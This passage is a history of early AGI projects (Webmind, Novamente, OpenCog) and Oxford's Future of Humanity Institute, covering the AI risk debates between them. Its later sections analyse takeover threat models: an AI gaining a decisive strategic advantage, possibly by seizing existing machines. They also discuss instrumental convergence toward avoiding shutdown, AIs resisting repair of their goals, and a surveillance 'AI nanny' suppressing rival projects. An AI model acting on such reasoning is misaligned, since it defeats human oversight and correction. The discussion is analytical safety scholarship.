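Goertzel had taught mathematics and computer science at several universities before he and some friends started Intelligenesis, a New York company that they later renamed Webmind. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described its aim as creating and selling "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". He wanted the program to read everything on the internet, understand much of it and put new information back. He hoped this would help turn the internet itself into a *global brain*, a new form of intelligence that no single person could design.

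In early 1998 the family of Lisa Pazer, the only real businessperson among the six founders, provided enough seed money for a few months. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* then attracted some wealthy readers, and a small Chicago venture-capital firm invested in early 1999. One of the firm's partners used to call it the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see, because if the company failed, they could at least say they had been in on an interesting swindle. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at UBS, invested a substantial sum that year and became chief executive.

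In his curriculum vitae, Goertzel (2021) gives the total as $21 million. This is about twice what Yudkowsky thought would pay for whole development teams. At one point Webmind had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. (Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, also worked there.)

Goertzel believed that most AI researchers were using the wrong method. They studied one mental ability at a time, but the best way to build reasoning as a separate program, for example, may not be the best way to build it into a whole mind. Webmind's AI therefore combined many methods that all worked on one shared store of knowledge. Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, described this store as a network of nodes, which stood for things like concepts, goals and procedures, and links between them. In outline, it worked like this:

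1. Activity spreads along the links, as in a simple neural network, and the program gives more computing time to nodes that are connected to important ones.
2. The program finds loose associations between nodes, and uses them to decide where to look for logical relations.
3. It splits and merges nodes to make new concepts, then uses reasoning to judge whether they are any good.
4. If it has an important goal that it cannot achieve, it assembles small programs, or *schemas*, out of pieces that have helped with similar goals. It recombines and mutates these and keeps the ones that work best.

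Each method was supposed to make up for the others' weaknesses. Evolution produces many ideas but wastes most of them, and logic can reject bad ideas but needs ideas to start from. Goertzel also came to think the program would have to learn language as a child does, by doing things in a shared world. It would understand "moving to a new house" by comparing it with moving a file from one directory to another. The company closed before the team got this part working.

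### How Webmind would improve itself

In April 2001 Goertzel thought he could finish a first version within nine to 24 months if he found the money. People would then teach it about programming, and it would practise by writing and improving simple programs. Once it had enough programming experience, perhaps a couple of years later, it would begin to rewrite its own code, and its intelligence would grow exponentially. Goertzel said he did not know how fast this growth would be, but guessed that it would take years rather than minutes to reach superhuman intelligence.

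Goertzel thought Yudkowsky wanted to bring in self-modification earlier, to reach the first fairly intelligent AI. He had not found a good way to do this himself. A small program can easily modify itself, but he considered such programs closer to primitive artificial life than to minds. Useful intelligence on an affordable computer needs many specialised parts, which make the program long and hard to improve. An AI would therefore have to be quite clever already before it could improve its own code much.

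Goertzel saw rewriting the whole program as a very large case of schema learning, one of two tasks that he thought needed vastly more computing power than a few dozen good PCs could supply. He planned to spread schema learning across millions of PCs around the world. The step that was meant to set off the intelligence explosion was therefore a much harder version of a task the company could not yet do on its own machines.

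### Why Webmind failed

At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first to combine all the modules. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, such as how speculative its reasoning should be.

Even 20 settings with three possible values each would give about 3.5 billion combinations, which would take over 6,600 years to try at one test a minute. Goertzel's solution was to tune each module separately and use the results as a starting point for the whole system. If the 20 settings were divided equally among ten modules, this would take only 90 tests. It works only if the values that suit a module by itself also suit it as part of the whole, yet Goertzel's main criticism of other researchers was that minds do not divide up so neatly. He reported that the separately tuned values had generally been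 at least acceptable so far.

Webmind sold one program that predicted financial markets from the news and another that sorted documents into categories. Goertzel believed both worked very well, but he found the market predictor almost impossible to sell because so many frauds and honest fools claimed to have a better way to predict the markets. Neither product used the full AI, because simpler programs with a few of its parts were faster.

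This was a fairly direct test of an idea that Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000 also relied on, that companies would pay for a weaker version of the AI while its makers worked on the real one. At Webmind, the products and the mind competed for the same money, and progress on one did not help much with the other. The test is not conclusive, because Yudkowsky's product was meant to understand computer code, which is closer to what a self-improving AI needs. But Webmind had far more money and staff than the Singularity Institute had at the time.

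After the technology market collapsed, an overseas media company that had agreed to invest in Webmind pulled out, following eight months of negotiations. Part of a replacement deal then fell through, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and the lack of a backer who would fund about five years of research before expecting a product. Investors sometimes fund chip makers this way, but a chip maker knows roughly what product its research will lead to.

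He also described the AI as three-quarters finished, and compared the staff to engineers who had built all of the world's first rocket except the nosecone. This is hard to believe, even if the engineers were as good as he says, because no one had ever finished a thinking machine and so there was no way to tell what fraction of one the company had built. Goertzel expected the AI to hold its first moderately intelligent conversations in 2002.

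### Peter Voss and the shortage of rivals

Goertzel did not think Webmind had much competition. To explain why, he quoted Peter Voss, an entrepreneur whom he described in April 2001 as a freelance AI theorist. According to Voss, 80% of people in AI did not believe in general intelligence. Of those who did, 80% thought that building it was impossible or a very long way off. Of the rest, 80% worked on specialised problems because these brought quicker results, and 80% of those left had the wrong theory.

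Voss's percentages imply that only one AI researcher in 625 was working on general intelligence with roughly the right ideas, and he added that nearly all of those few lacked the money to do it properly. The percentages were obviously guesses, and the last one depends on knowing which theory is correct. But the argument explains why someone might start a company, since a university department or a large firm would probably hire from the other 624.

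Voss later founded Adaptive A.I., another company that meant to build general intelligence as a business. His list of reasons why people who believed in general intelligence worked on something narrower included commercial pressure, which any such company could face. Webmind had already started doing narrower work by 1999. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) still described most AI research and development as narrow, though they also found projects dedicated to general AI.

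### From Novamente to OpenCog

Goertzel founded his next company, Novamente, in 2001. This time most of the money came from customers. Novamente won more than 20 consulting contracts, and Goertzel led a team of 15 programmers and scientists, with two people in sales and marketing. The team wrote language tools for United States Army intelligence, extracted information from medical papers for the National Institutes of Health, and made intelligent virtual dogs for a company that built online worlds. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) puts Novamente's size at more than 20 people and describes its core software, the Novamente Cognition Engine, as proprietary.

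Consulting gave Novamente a steadier income than Webmind ever had, and no single investor could end the company by pulling out. But customers were paying for virtual dogs and database work, so a team about one-seventh the size of Webmind's had to fit its work on general AI around those projects.

Goertzel also wanted general AI to become a recognised research field. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, which Novamente sponsored, was meant to encourage "powerful and ethically positive" AGI. web3.lu (2013) dates the institute to 2001 and credits the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, the critic of Drexler's strategy, who used it in 1997. Goertzel chaired the institute's first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. An annual AGI conference began in Memphis in 2008 and later met at Google and at Oxford. The conference may have done more than any of the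 software to change Voss's percentages, because it brought together people whom the rest of the profession regarded as eccentric.

In 2008 Goertzel released part of Novamente's code as OpenCog, which anyone could use and contribute to. The Singularity Institute and Novamente provided the first funds. The institute had dropped its own open-source plan eight years earlier, and its 2004 policy ruled out potentially catastrophic projects unless they were proven safe, so it presumably did not think OpenCog was close to dangerous. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in title, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute's support for OpenCog faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader.

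OpenCog then relied heavily on Hong Kong, where a public innovation fund paid for university projects if an industry sponsor covered a tenth of the cost. Between 2010 and 2016 Novamente sponsored three projects at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, each of which paid six or seven programmers to work on OpenCog. The programmers used it to control characters in video games, to help toy robots learn and form emotional bonds, and to build virtual agents that would guide people's choice of media.

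Some of the sponsor's share came from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. He had given Goertzel $100,000 in 2001 for research on general AI. Between 2010 and 2015, after serving a jail sentence in Florida, Epstein provided at least $113,000 more through a non-profit. The three projects received HK$8.9 million (about US$1.1 million) from the fund, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by The Indian Express' *Jeffrey Epstein gave funds to AI researcher Ben Goertzel* (2026). No evidence links Goertzel to Epstein's crimes, and he has said that he regrets taking the money. In an interview for Vashon-Maury Island Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026), he called the amount trivial compared with the tens of millions of dollars his AI projects had received. But Epstein's money was important to the Hong Kong grants, because each dollar from a sponsor could bring in about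 nine from the government.

Goertzel became chief scientist of the robot maker Hanson Robotics in 2014. In 2017 he was the main founder of SingularityNET, a platform for selling AI services that also carries out AGI research. As an open-source project, OpenCog could not go bankrupt as Webmind had. But it never had as large a team, and it did not produce the self-improving AI that Goertzel had once expected within a few years.

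### The "Scary Idea"

In the autumn of 2010, Goertzel wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments with objections. Several told him that building an AGI without proof that it was Friendly was practically the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped he would fail. He responded with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), an essay on what he considered the institute's central mistake. The essay defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

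He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he had not found a clear argument anywhere for why this was likely, so he put one together from things he had heard people at the institute say:

| Premise | Goertzel's opinion |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced |
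| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could rapidly come to have little respect for them | Doubtful. Human values have changed over time and already take many forms, so he considered them fairly robust |
| At a certain level of intelligence, an AI is fairly likely to go through a hard takeoff, which people could do little to stop | Possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person. He expected AI to reach that level somewhat gradually |
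| Unless the AI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist | Unknown. He expected experiments with early AIs to show what the odds depend on |

The premise that Goertzel found most plausible supports the argument least, because nobody would choose an AI's design at random. It matters only if designers' good intentions have little effect on the AI they build. His answer to the claim that human values are fragile is weaker than it looks, because although those values have changed a great deal, the people who held them had similar brains and needed one another's help. An AI could lack both restraints.

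Goertzel had a better case on takeoff. The institute's argument, as he reconstructed it, depends on both a hard takeoff and a bad result being likely. Suppose (the numbers are not his) that the chance of a hard takeoff is 40%, and that half of hard takeoffs from unproven designs would kill everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 20%. Goertzel would be right that the Scary Idea is false, since 20% is not "highly likely". But refuting the Scary Idea as he defined it is not enough to show that he should go ahead, because a 20% risk is still very high. Hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

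He therefore needed an argument that waiting was worse. He argued partly that advanced AGI could cure diseases, and suggested that people who blocked it over speculative worries were "killing my grandma". Deaths from delay matter, but only about 0.8% of the world's population died each year at that time. Even if AGI could have prevented all of those deaths, and counting only people already alive, a year's delay would have saved more lives on balance if it had reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

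Goertzel's other reasons are harder to rebut with a calculation. He suspected that people would need AGI's help to cope with the dangers of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI. He was also sure that humanity would not voluntarily stop technological progress, whatever he did with his own career.

### Learning safety by building

Goertzel doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. A proof about a real computer depends on the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise. It would also need a precise statement of the goal, but people know their values mostly through experience and empathy and cannot write them down exactly. He thought an AI would learn human values best by living with people, and the results of such learning are hard to guarantee.

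He had sketched an AI, GOLEM, that might keep to its original goals in a provable way, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any highly intelligent system on affordable hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His alternative was to proceed as scientists usually do:

1. Build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists, video-game characters and robot servants.
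2. Study how they think and behave, with particular attention to their ethics.
3. Use the results to develop a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
4. Let humanity decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and keep dangerous technology under control.

This plan depends on a period when AIs are advanced enough for people to learn something about superhuman AI from them, but cannot yet take off. Goertzel expected this period to last for years. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that nobody knew which abilities a takeoff required. Neither could check how long the period would last, but if Yudkowsky was right, an experiment with an artificial toddler could start a takeoff without warning.

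Even with plenty of time, the experiments might mislead. An artificial toddler, like a human one, may behave well because it lacks the power to do otherwise. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had also argued, in their paper of the same year, that an AI with damaged goals might not want anyone to repair them. An experimenter can correct a robot servant that resists, but correcting something cleverer than the experimenter is much harder, so the lessons from robot servants may not apply to it.

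Readers continued the argument in a LessWrong thread about the essay. One responded to the argument that somebody would build AGI anyway by saying that making a superintelligence you don't want is just as bad as letting someone else make one, even if yours is slightly nicer. Others were closer to Goertzel's view. One thought there were many possible outcomes between an AI that fails to pursue exactly what people value and an AI that exterminates them. Another expected Friendliness to be an easier problem than AGI, and concluded that more people should work on Friendliness rather than fewer on AGI.

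In January 2012 the institute's executive director, Muehlhauser, opened a written dialogue with Goertzel, whom the institute's leaders did not treat as an enemy. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with points of agreement, including that technology can prevent involuntary death and that humanity is on a risky course in general. The two men shared most of the hopes that had brought people to the extropians mailing list, and disagreed mainly about whether to build something first.

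### Open development and the AI nanny

Goertzel did not expect a guarantee of safety, so he looked for ways to improve the odds. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that even without a guarantee, people had options besides holding AGI back or pursuing it recklessly. Open-source development suited this approach. If early AIs are the best source of knowledge about safety, it helps if many people can run them, look inside them and compare results. An open project can also survive the loss of its funding, an advantage Goertzel had good reason to value after Webmind.

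However, in the 2010 essay he worried much more that "nasty humans" would use early AGIs for massive destruction than that a hard takeoff would go wrong. Publishing the code gives those people the AGI. He said that people must think hard about this danger and protect themselves, but he did not say how an open project could do that.

In 2011 Goertzel developed the idea of an AI nanny into a proposal for a powerful but limited AGI that would keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. He thought it could probably be built. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he gave it surveillance powers and only mildly superhuman intelligence, and acknowledged that it might prevent the Singularity permanently. According to the LessWrong reference page *Nanny AI*, it would also have to reinterpret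 its goals when people asked it to, prevent any technology that could get in its way, and hand over to another AI at a fixed time.

Openness and the nanny are quite compatible at first. If people have studied early AIs in public, they have some basis for deciding whether they want a nanny, and outside experts can check its design before anyone switches it on. With a secret project, the public would first hear of the nanny when it took charge.

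Open development of AGI would have to end once the nanny was running, because the nanny has to prevent anyone from building a stronger AI. By then, open development would already have given every potential rival most of the parts. The nanny would also have strong inhibitions against changing itself, whereas a rival could improve freely. If the nanny's ability stays at 110 and a rival starts at 100 and gains 10% with each redesign, the rival overtakes it after two redesigns. The nanny would therefore have to find every such project early and shut it down, including projects by people using code that Goertzel had encouraged them to download.

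The proposal also makes it matter more who is first. Goertzel had expected Webmind's takeoff to last for years, with people joining in as part of a global brain, so the first team would have no obvious way to rule everyone else. A nanny that watches the whole world and forbids competitors is close to what Bostrom called a singleton. Whoever wrote its goals would have more power than any government, at least until the handover. Goertzel wanted humanity to make the decision together, but he did not expect it to agree to halt technology voluntarily. People who disagreed with the decision would also have access to the code.

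Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon made the more basic objection that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel could reply that his nanny would be much less intelligent than a full superintelligence and would not keep rewriting itself, which does make the task easier. But he had also argued that any highly intelligent AI built with realistic resources would be partly unpredictable, and he was now proposing to put one in charge of the world's surveillance. The nanny would also have to give up that power on a date its designers had chosen in advance, although it was to be built because nobody knew how long people would need.

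## The Future of Humanity Institute: studying the problem inside a university

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's future rather than to build an AI. He wanted a few people with wide interests to work out which developments could destroy or transform humanity, and then to convince others that the subject mattered. Officials and scientists probably found it easier to take these ideas seriously when they came from Oxford than from a mailing list or a small charity. But FHI also had to answer to a philosophy faculty that hired people and judged research very differently.

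### Martin's gift and the later donors

The first money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who believed that humanity would either succeed or fail in the twenty-first century. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, puts Martin's 2005 gift to Oxford at more than £70 million, the largest the university had ever received. FHI got a small part of it, enough for a few people for three years. Bostrom could pay only three researchers besides himself. One was Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and fellow extropian, who stayed until the end and wrote the institute's final report. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives these as the main sources of money:

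| Period | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School, which Martin funded | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School, for a programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks | $1.8 million |
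| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million over eleven years, or a little under £400,000 a year, which is similar in scale to the Singularity Institute in 2011. The 2018 grant was more than three times the total from those four sources.

For most of its first decade, FHI therefore took work it would not otherwise have chosen. Amlin, for example, wanted to know whether insurers might fail together because they all relied on the same few catastrophe models. Sandberg considered this work useful but not a natural fit.

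### How AI became the main subject

On the first version of its website, in October 2005, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". FHI rewrote its aims many times over the next fifteen years, but none of the versions that Sandberg reprints mentions AI.

At first, superhuman AI was one of several subjects FHI studied. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of improving human abilities, particularly thinking. The researchers also studied catastrophes that could threaten humanity, and how to reason about events that have never happened. In 2007 they held a workshop on copying human brains into software, and the next year Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for doing it. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was again only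 one of many topics.

Sandberg writes in one place that AI was a major focus from FHI's earliest days, but in another that it was not yet a core part of the academic research when Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The early projects fit the second description better. Bostrom had been interested in AI for years, and had predicted in a 1997 paper that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. But FHI did not organise its research around AI until his chapter on the subject grew into a separate book.

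The change took about two years. By 2010 the work on human enhancement was ending, partly because its likely effects over the coming years looked small next to those of AI. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically on AI and circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. (Dewey later assessed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy.) Drexler also joined in 2011, twenty-five years after founding the Foresight Institute.

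The same year, Bostrom started the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology to study long-range technological change and its effects on society. Its best-known result came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne and had little to do with superintelligence. They developed a new way to estimate which jobs machines could take over, and concluded that 47% might be at risk. Sandberg says this claim is widely cited and misunderstood.

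### Changing the order of inventions

Several of FHI's main ideas about strategy are older than FHI. Bostrom introduced differential technological development in a 2002 paper. He doubted that people could permanently prevent a technology that was possible and useful, but thought they might be able to change when it arrived. He therefore argued that they should slow technologies that increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential) and speed up technologies that reduce it. This is more selective than promoting or opposing progress in general.

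The principle alone does not settle whether to hurry towards AI. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 20% chance, but that a superintelligence that turns out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80%. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 relied on reasoning like this. But if nanotechnology comes first and people use the extra years to halve the risk from superintelligence, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and waiting is slightly better. So it matters a great deal whether people will use the time well, and FHI could at least help with that.

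The principle is also hard to apply when the same research both improves safety and encourages the development of more powerful AI. For example, a better method of getting an AI to follow instructions makes it safer but also more useful, which encourages companies to build more powerful AIs.

In 2003 Bostrom also argued that if humanity could eventually settle much of the universe, every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of potential happiness, but extinction would waste all of it. If a good future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million of those years, so a delay that makes extinction less likely is nearly always justified. This argument counts people who might live in the future as much as people alive now, whereas Goertzel was thinking mainly of the living when he complained that delay was killing people's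 grandmothers.

### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently powerful friendly AI would be a singleton. A moral code could also be one if everyone followed it and it enforced itself.

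All of these can solve global coordination problems. Countries in an arms race may all prefer to stop, but none wants to stop alone. A singleton could stop them all. Bostrom also thought it could prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and keep one state or small group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources.

The main danger is a bad singleton. When a state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave and its neighbours can overtake it or show it a better way, but a singleton would have no neighbours. With good enough surveillance it might last forever, and the power that lets it stop arms races would also let it stop reformers. Bostrom thought life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He based this partly on the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international institutions, which is rather weak evidence,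 since even the largest of these have always had rivals.

Bostrom noted that a singleton could also form if one group gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up. This might produce the kind of inequality he wanted a singleton to prevent. He suggested that a singleton created before anyone had such a lead could share the benefits more fairly.

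### What a six-month lead is worth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether the first project gets one depends largely on the speed of the takeoff.

Suppose that two projects are six months apart, and that during a takeoff an AI's ability grows by a steady percentage until it is 1,000 times what it was at the start. (The factor of 1,000 is arbitrary.)

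| | Takeoff lasts one month | Takeoff lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's progress when the rival's takeoff begins | Finished five months ago | 5% of the way through |
| Time during which both are in takeoff | None | Nine and a half years |
| Leader's ability compared with the rival's at that point | 1,000 times | About 1.4 times |

In the first case, the leader has a superintelligence for five months before its rival begins to take off. In the second, the two are close together for years, so the rival has time to hire the leader's staff, steal its code or ask a government for help, and other projects will probably join the race. Bostrom therefore expected a fast takeoff to favour a single winner and a slow one to leave several powerful projects.

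The table does not show how long an AI takes to turn ability into power. With a one-month takeoff, the rival finishes six months after the leader. If the leader's AI needs a year to build the factories or weapons it would use to dominate the world, the rival will finish its own takeoff before they are built. A fast takeoff gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage only if the AI can also act quickly, for instance by taking over existing machines.

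It also matters whether the people in charge of the project or the AI itself would hold the advantage. FHI researchers developed two claims about this. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind or wise. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that very different goals would give an AI reason to do some of the same things, such as gather resources and avoid being switched off. If both are right, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage and the wrong goals would be dangerous even if nobody had given it a harmful goal.

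Drexler, who worked at FHI, disagreed with part of this picture. In a 2019 report, he argued that people often have little need for a single agent with goals of its own and could get much of the benefit of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services. This resembles Karnofsky's proposal for tools and has the same weakness, since somebody may build an agent anyway.

### The case for working together

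Bostrom thought a lead could be useful for safety, but he did not recommend that careful people try to win a race. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that projects should collaborate and develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Rivals have a strong reason to skip precautions that cost them time, and they may also end up fighting each other. (He and two colleagues also built a formal model of such a race.)

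He also argued that the prize would be big enough to share. For example, suppose that two equal rivals can either race, with a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, or work together, with a 10% chance. If each values the whole prize at 100, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40, to each of them. If each values half the prize at 50, collaboration is worth 0.9 × 50, or 45, only slightly more. But since nobody needs half a universe to live extremely well, each might value half the prize at 90. Collaboration is then worth 0.9 × 90, or 81, about twice as much as racing.

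This depends on what the rivals want. A government will value its own half much less if it thinks its rival would use the other half to do terrible things, and someone who wants power over others cannot share it at all. Each side also has to believe the other will keep its word.

Cullen O'Keefe and others at FHI tackled the last problem in 2020 by proposing a *windfall clause*, an AI company's advance promise to share extremely large profits with humanity. A company might well make the promise while such profits seem unlikely, because it costs little then. But the promise would be very hard to enforce against a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

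Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague also identified the *unilateralist's curse*, a reason to prefer that fewer groups decide independently. If any one of several well-meaning groups can release something dangerous, the group that most underestimates the risk determines whether it is released. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that their AI is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%, compared with 19% for two groups.

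### When openness helps and when it harms

In late 2015 OpenAI's founders announced that they would develop AI in the open, partly to keep a small group from controlling it. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) describes the disagreement that followed, both inside and outside the AI safety community. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper by Bostrom that FHI first released in 2016, distinguishes openness about code, scientific ideas, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals. Bostrom argues that these do not all have the same effects.

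In the short and medium term, he thought more openness would probably do good, because more people could use the technology. In the long term, he was concerned about two problems. The *control problem* is how to design an AI that does what its makers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people who control the AI to use it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder by bringing rivals closer together. Bostrom gave the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. A project with a comfortable lead can wait, but in a close race, waiting would let a less careful project take the lead. Similarly, if a safe AI runs at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, only a project that is far ahead can use it without losing its lead.

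The political effects of openness are less clear. If everyone has the same algorithms, a small group is less likely to take all the benefits, which was part of OpenAI's reasoning. But whoever owns the most computing power then has an advantage, so influence over AI would depend more on existing wealth and government power. Openness could also favour small groups, if the last step is a single clever idea that anyone could have once the rest is public.

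Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and another 100 people work alone. If development is closed and a group's chances grow with the square of its size, the laboratory wins about 99% of the time. If everyone shares their results and chances are proportional to size, someone working alone wins half the time. Bostrom did not know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, so he left open which effect would be larger.

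Bostrom was sceptical that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check. Drexler had hoped in 1986 that AI systems of different designs could do this, but laboratories that share their code will tend to produce similar designs, perhaps with the same flaw. The AIs could also balance each other and still ignore people. Bostrom pointed out that competition among early humans did little for the other human species they lived alongside.

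He reached some firmer conclusions. Openness about safety methods and goals seemed good on almost any view, and he wanted outsiders to be able to help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He was more worried about publishing code, scientific ideas and possibly capabilities, because these help rivals catch up. A laboratory can follow this advice without settling the larger question, although in practice a safety method may reveal a lot about the AI it is designed for.

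Ten years later, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reported that AI developers still had no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to let anyone download an advanced model. It proposed several levels of release that depend on how safe a model has proved to be, which is close to Bostrom's view that openness is a matter of degree.

### Influencing whoever would be first

Yudkowsky and Goertzel had both hoped to write the first AGI themselves. FHI instead tried to change what the eventual builders believed and what methods they had available. This strategy made sense for a small institute because it did not require guessing correctly how to build an AI or raising enough money to compete, though FHI did have to reach the right people and convince them.

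The institute reached many of the people it wanted to influence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at the 2011 conference. Bostrom and a colleague mailed copies of *Superintelligence* to people they wanted to read it. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, who soon afterwards co-founded OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Bostrom also briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

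FHI also had some technical influence. According to Ough, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI using people's judgements of its answers. Ough also reports that dozens of former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, because a technical solution would not ensure that anyone used it. The programme became FHI's largest team.

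The strategy's weakness was that FHI could not control what people did with its ideas. Someone who reads that the first superintelligence could dominate the world may decide to be more careful, or to build it before anyone else does. Ough suggests that executives such as Altman might have been less aware of AGI's potential if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This is hard to test, since some of the people building AGI were committed to it before the book came out. When Ough asked whether FHI had been a success, Bostrom said it was too early to tell.

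Critics also questioned the research itself. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of it was low quality and perhaps harmful. She thought it separated risks such as AI and disease too sharply and left out the institutions that produce them. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, thought the field was moving towards many AI systems rather than the single dominant one in Bostrom's best-known examples, but he gave FHI credit for backing up its fame with serious research.

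### The closure

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money. Much of the £13.3 million grant therefore remained unspent, and many researchers left. The governance team became an independent organisation in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

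Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. In a statement to Ough, the university said it regularly considers the best structures for its research, had decided to close FHI after doing so, and recognised the institute's important contribution. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI.

The staff blamed the faculty for the closure. Their closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. One administrator counted 308 emails that FHI had to read or write before it could use a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. FHI wanted to hire quickly and from many fields, while the faculty was used to replacing specialists when they retired, for example in ancient philosophy.

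Some of FHI's own people thought it was partly at fault. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. His resignation letter, which eventually reached the faculty, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting the university.

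In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he apologised for it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom said he later asked whether the email had anything to do with the institute's closure, and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted this account.

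The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the decline, though it may have driven away allies when FHI needed them. The accounts are otherwise mostly consistent. FHI had protected its researchers from the university's demands for years, and had made few friends there who would defend it. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with an entirely new staff.

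## DeepMind: a company founded to build general intelligence first

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They meant to build the first general AI themselves, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute was trying to influence whoever would build it. An interviewer at Stanford's business school summed up their plan as solving intelligence and then solving everything else (Stanford GSB, 2026). Webmind had started with a similar ambition in 1998 and run out of money in three years. Within four years of its founding, DeepMind had results that made Google and Facebook compete to buy it.

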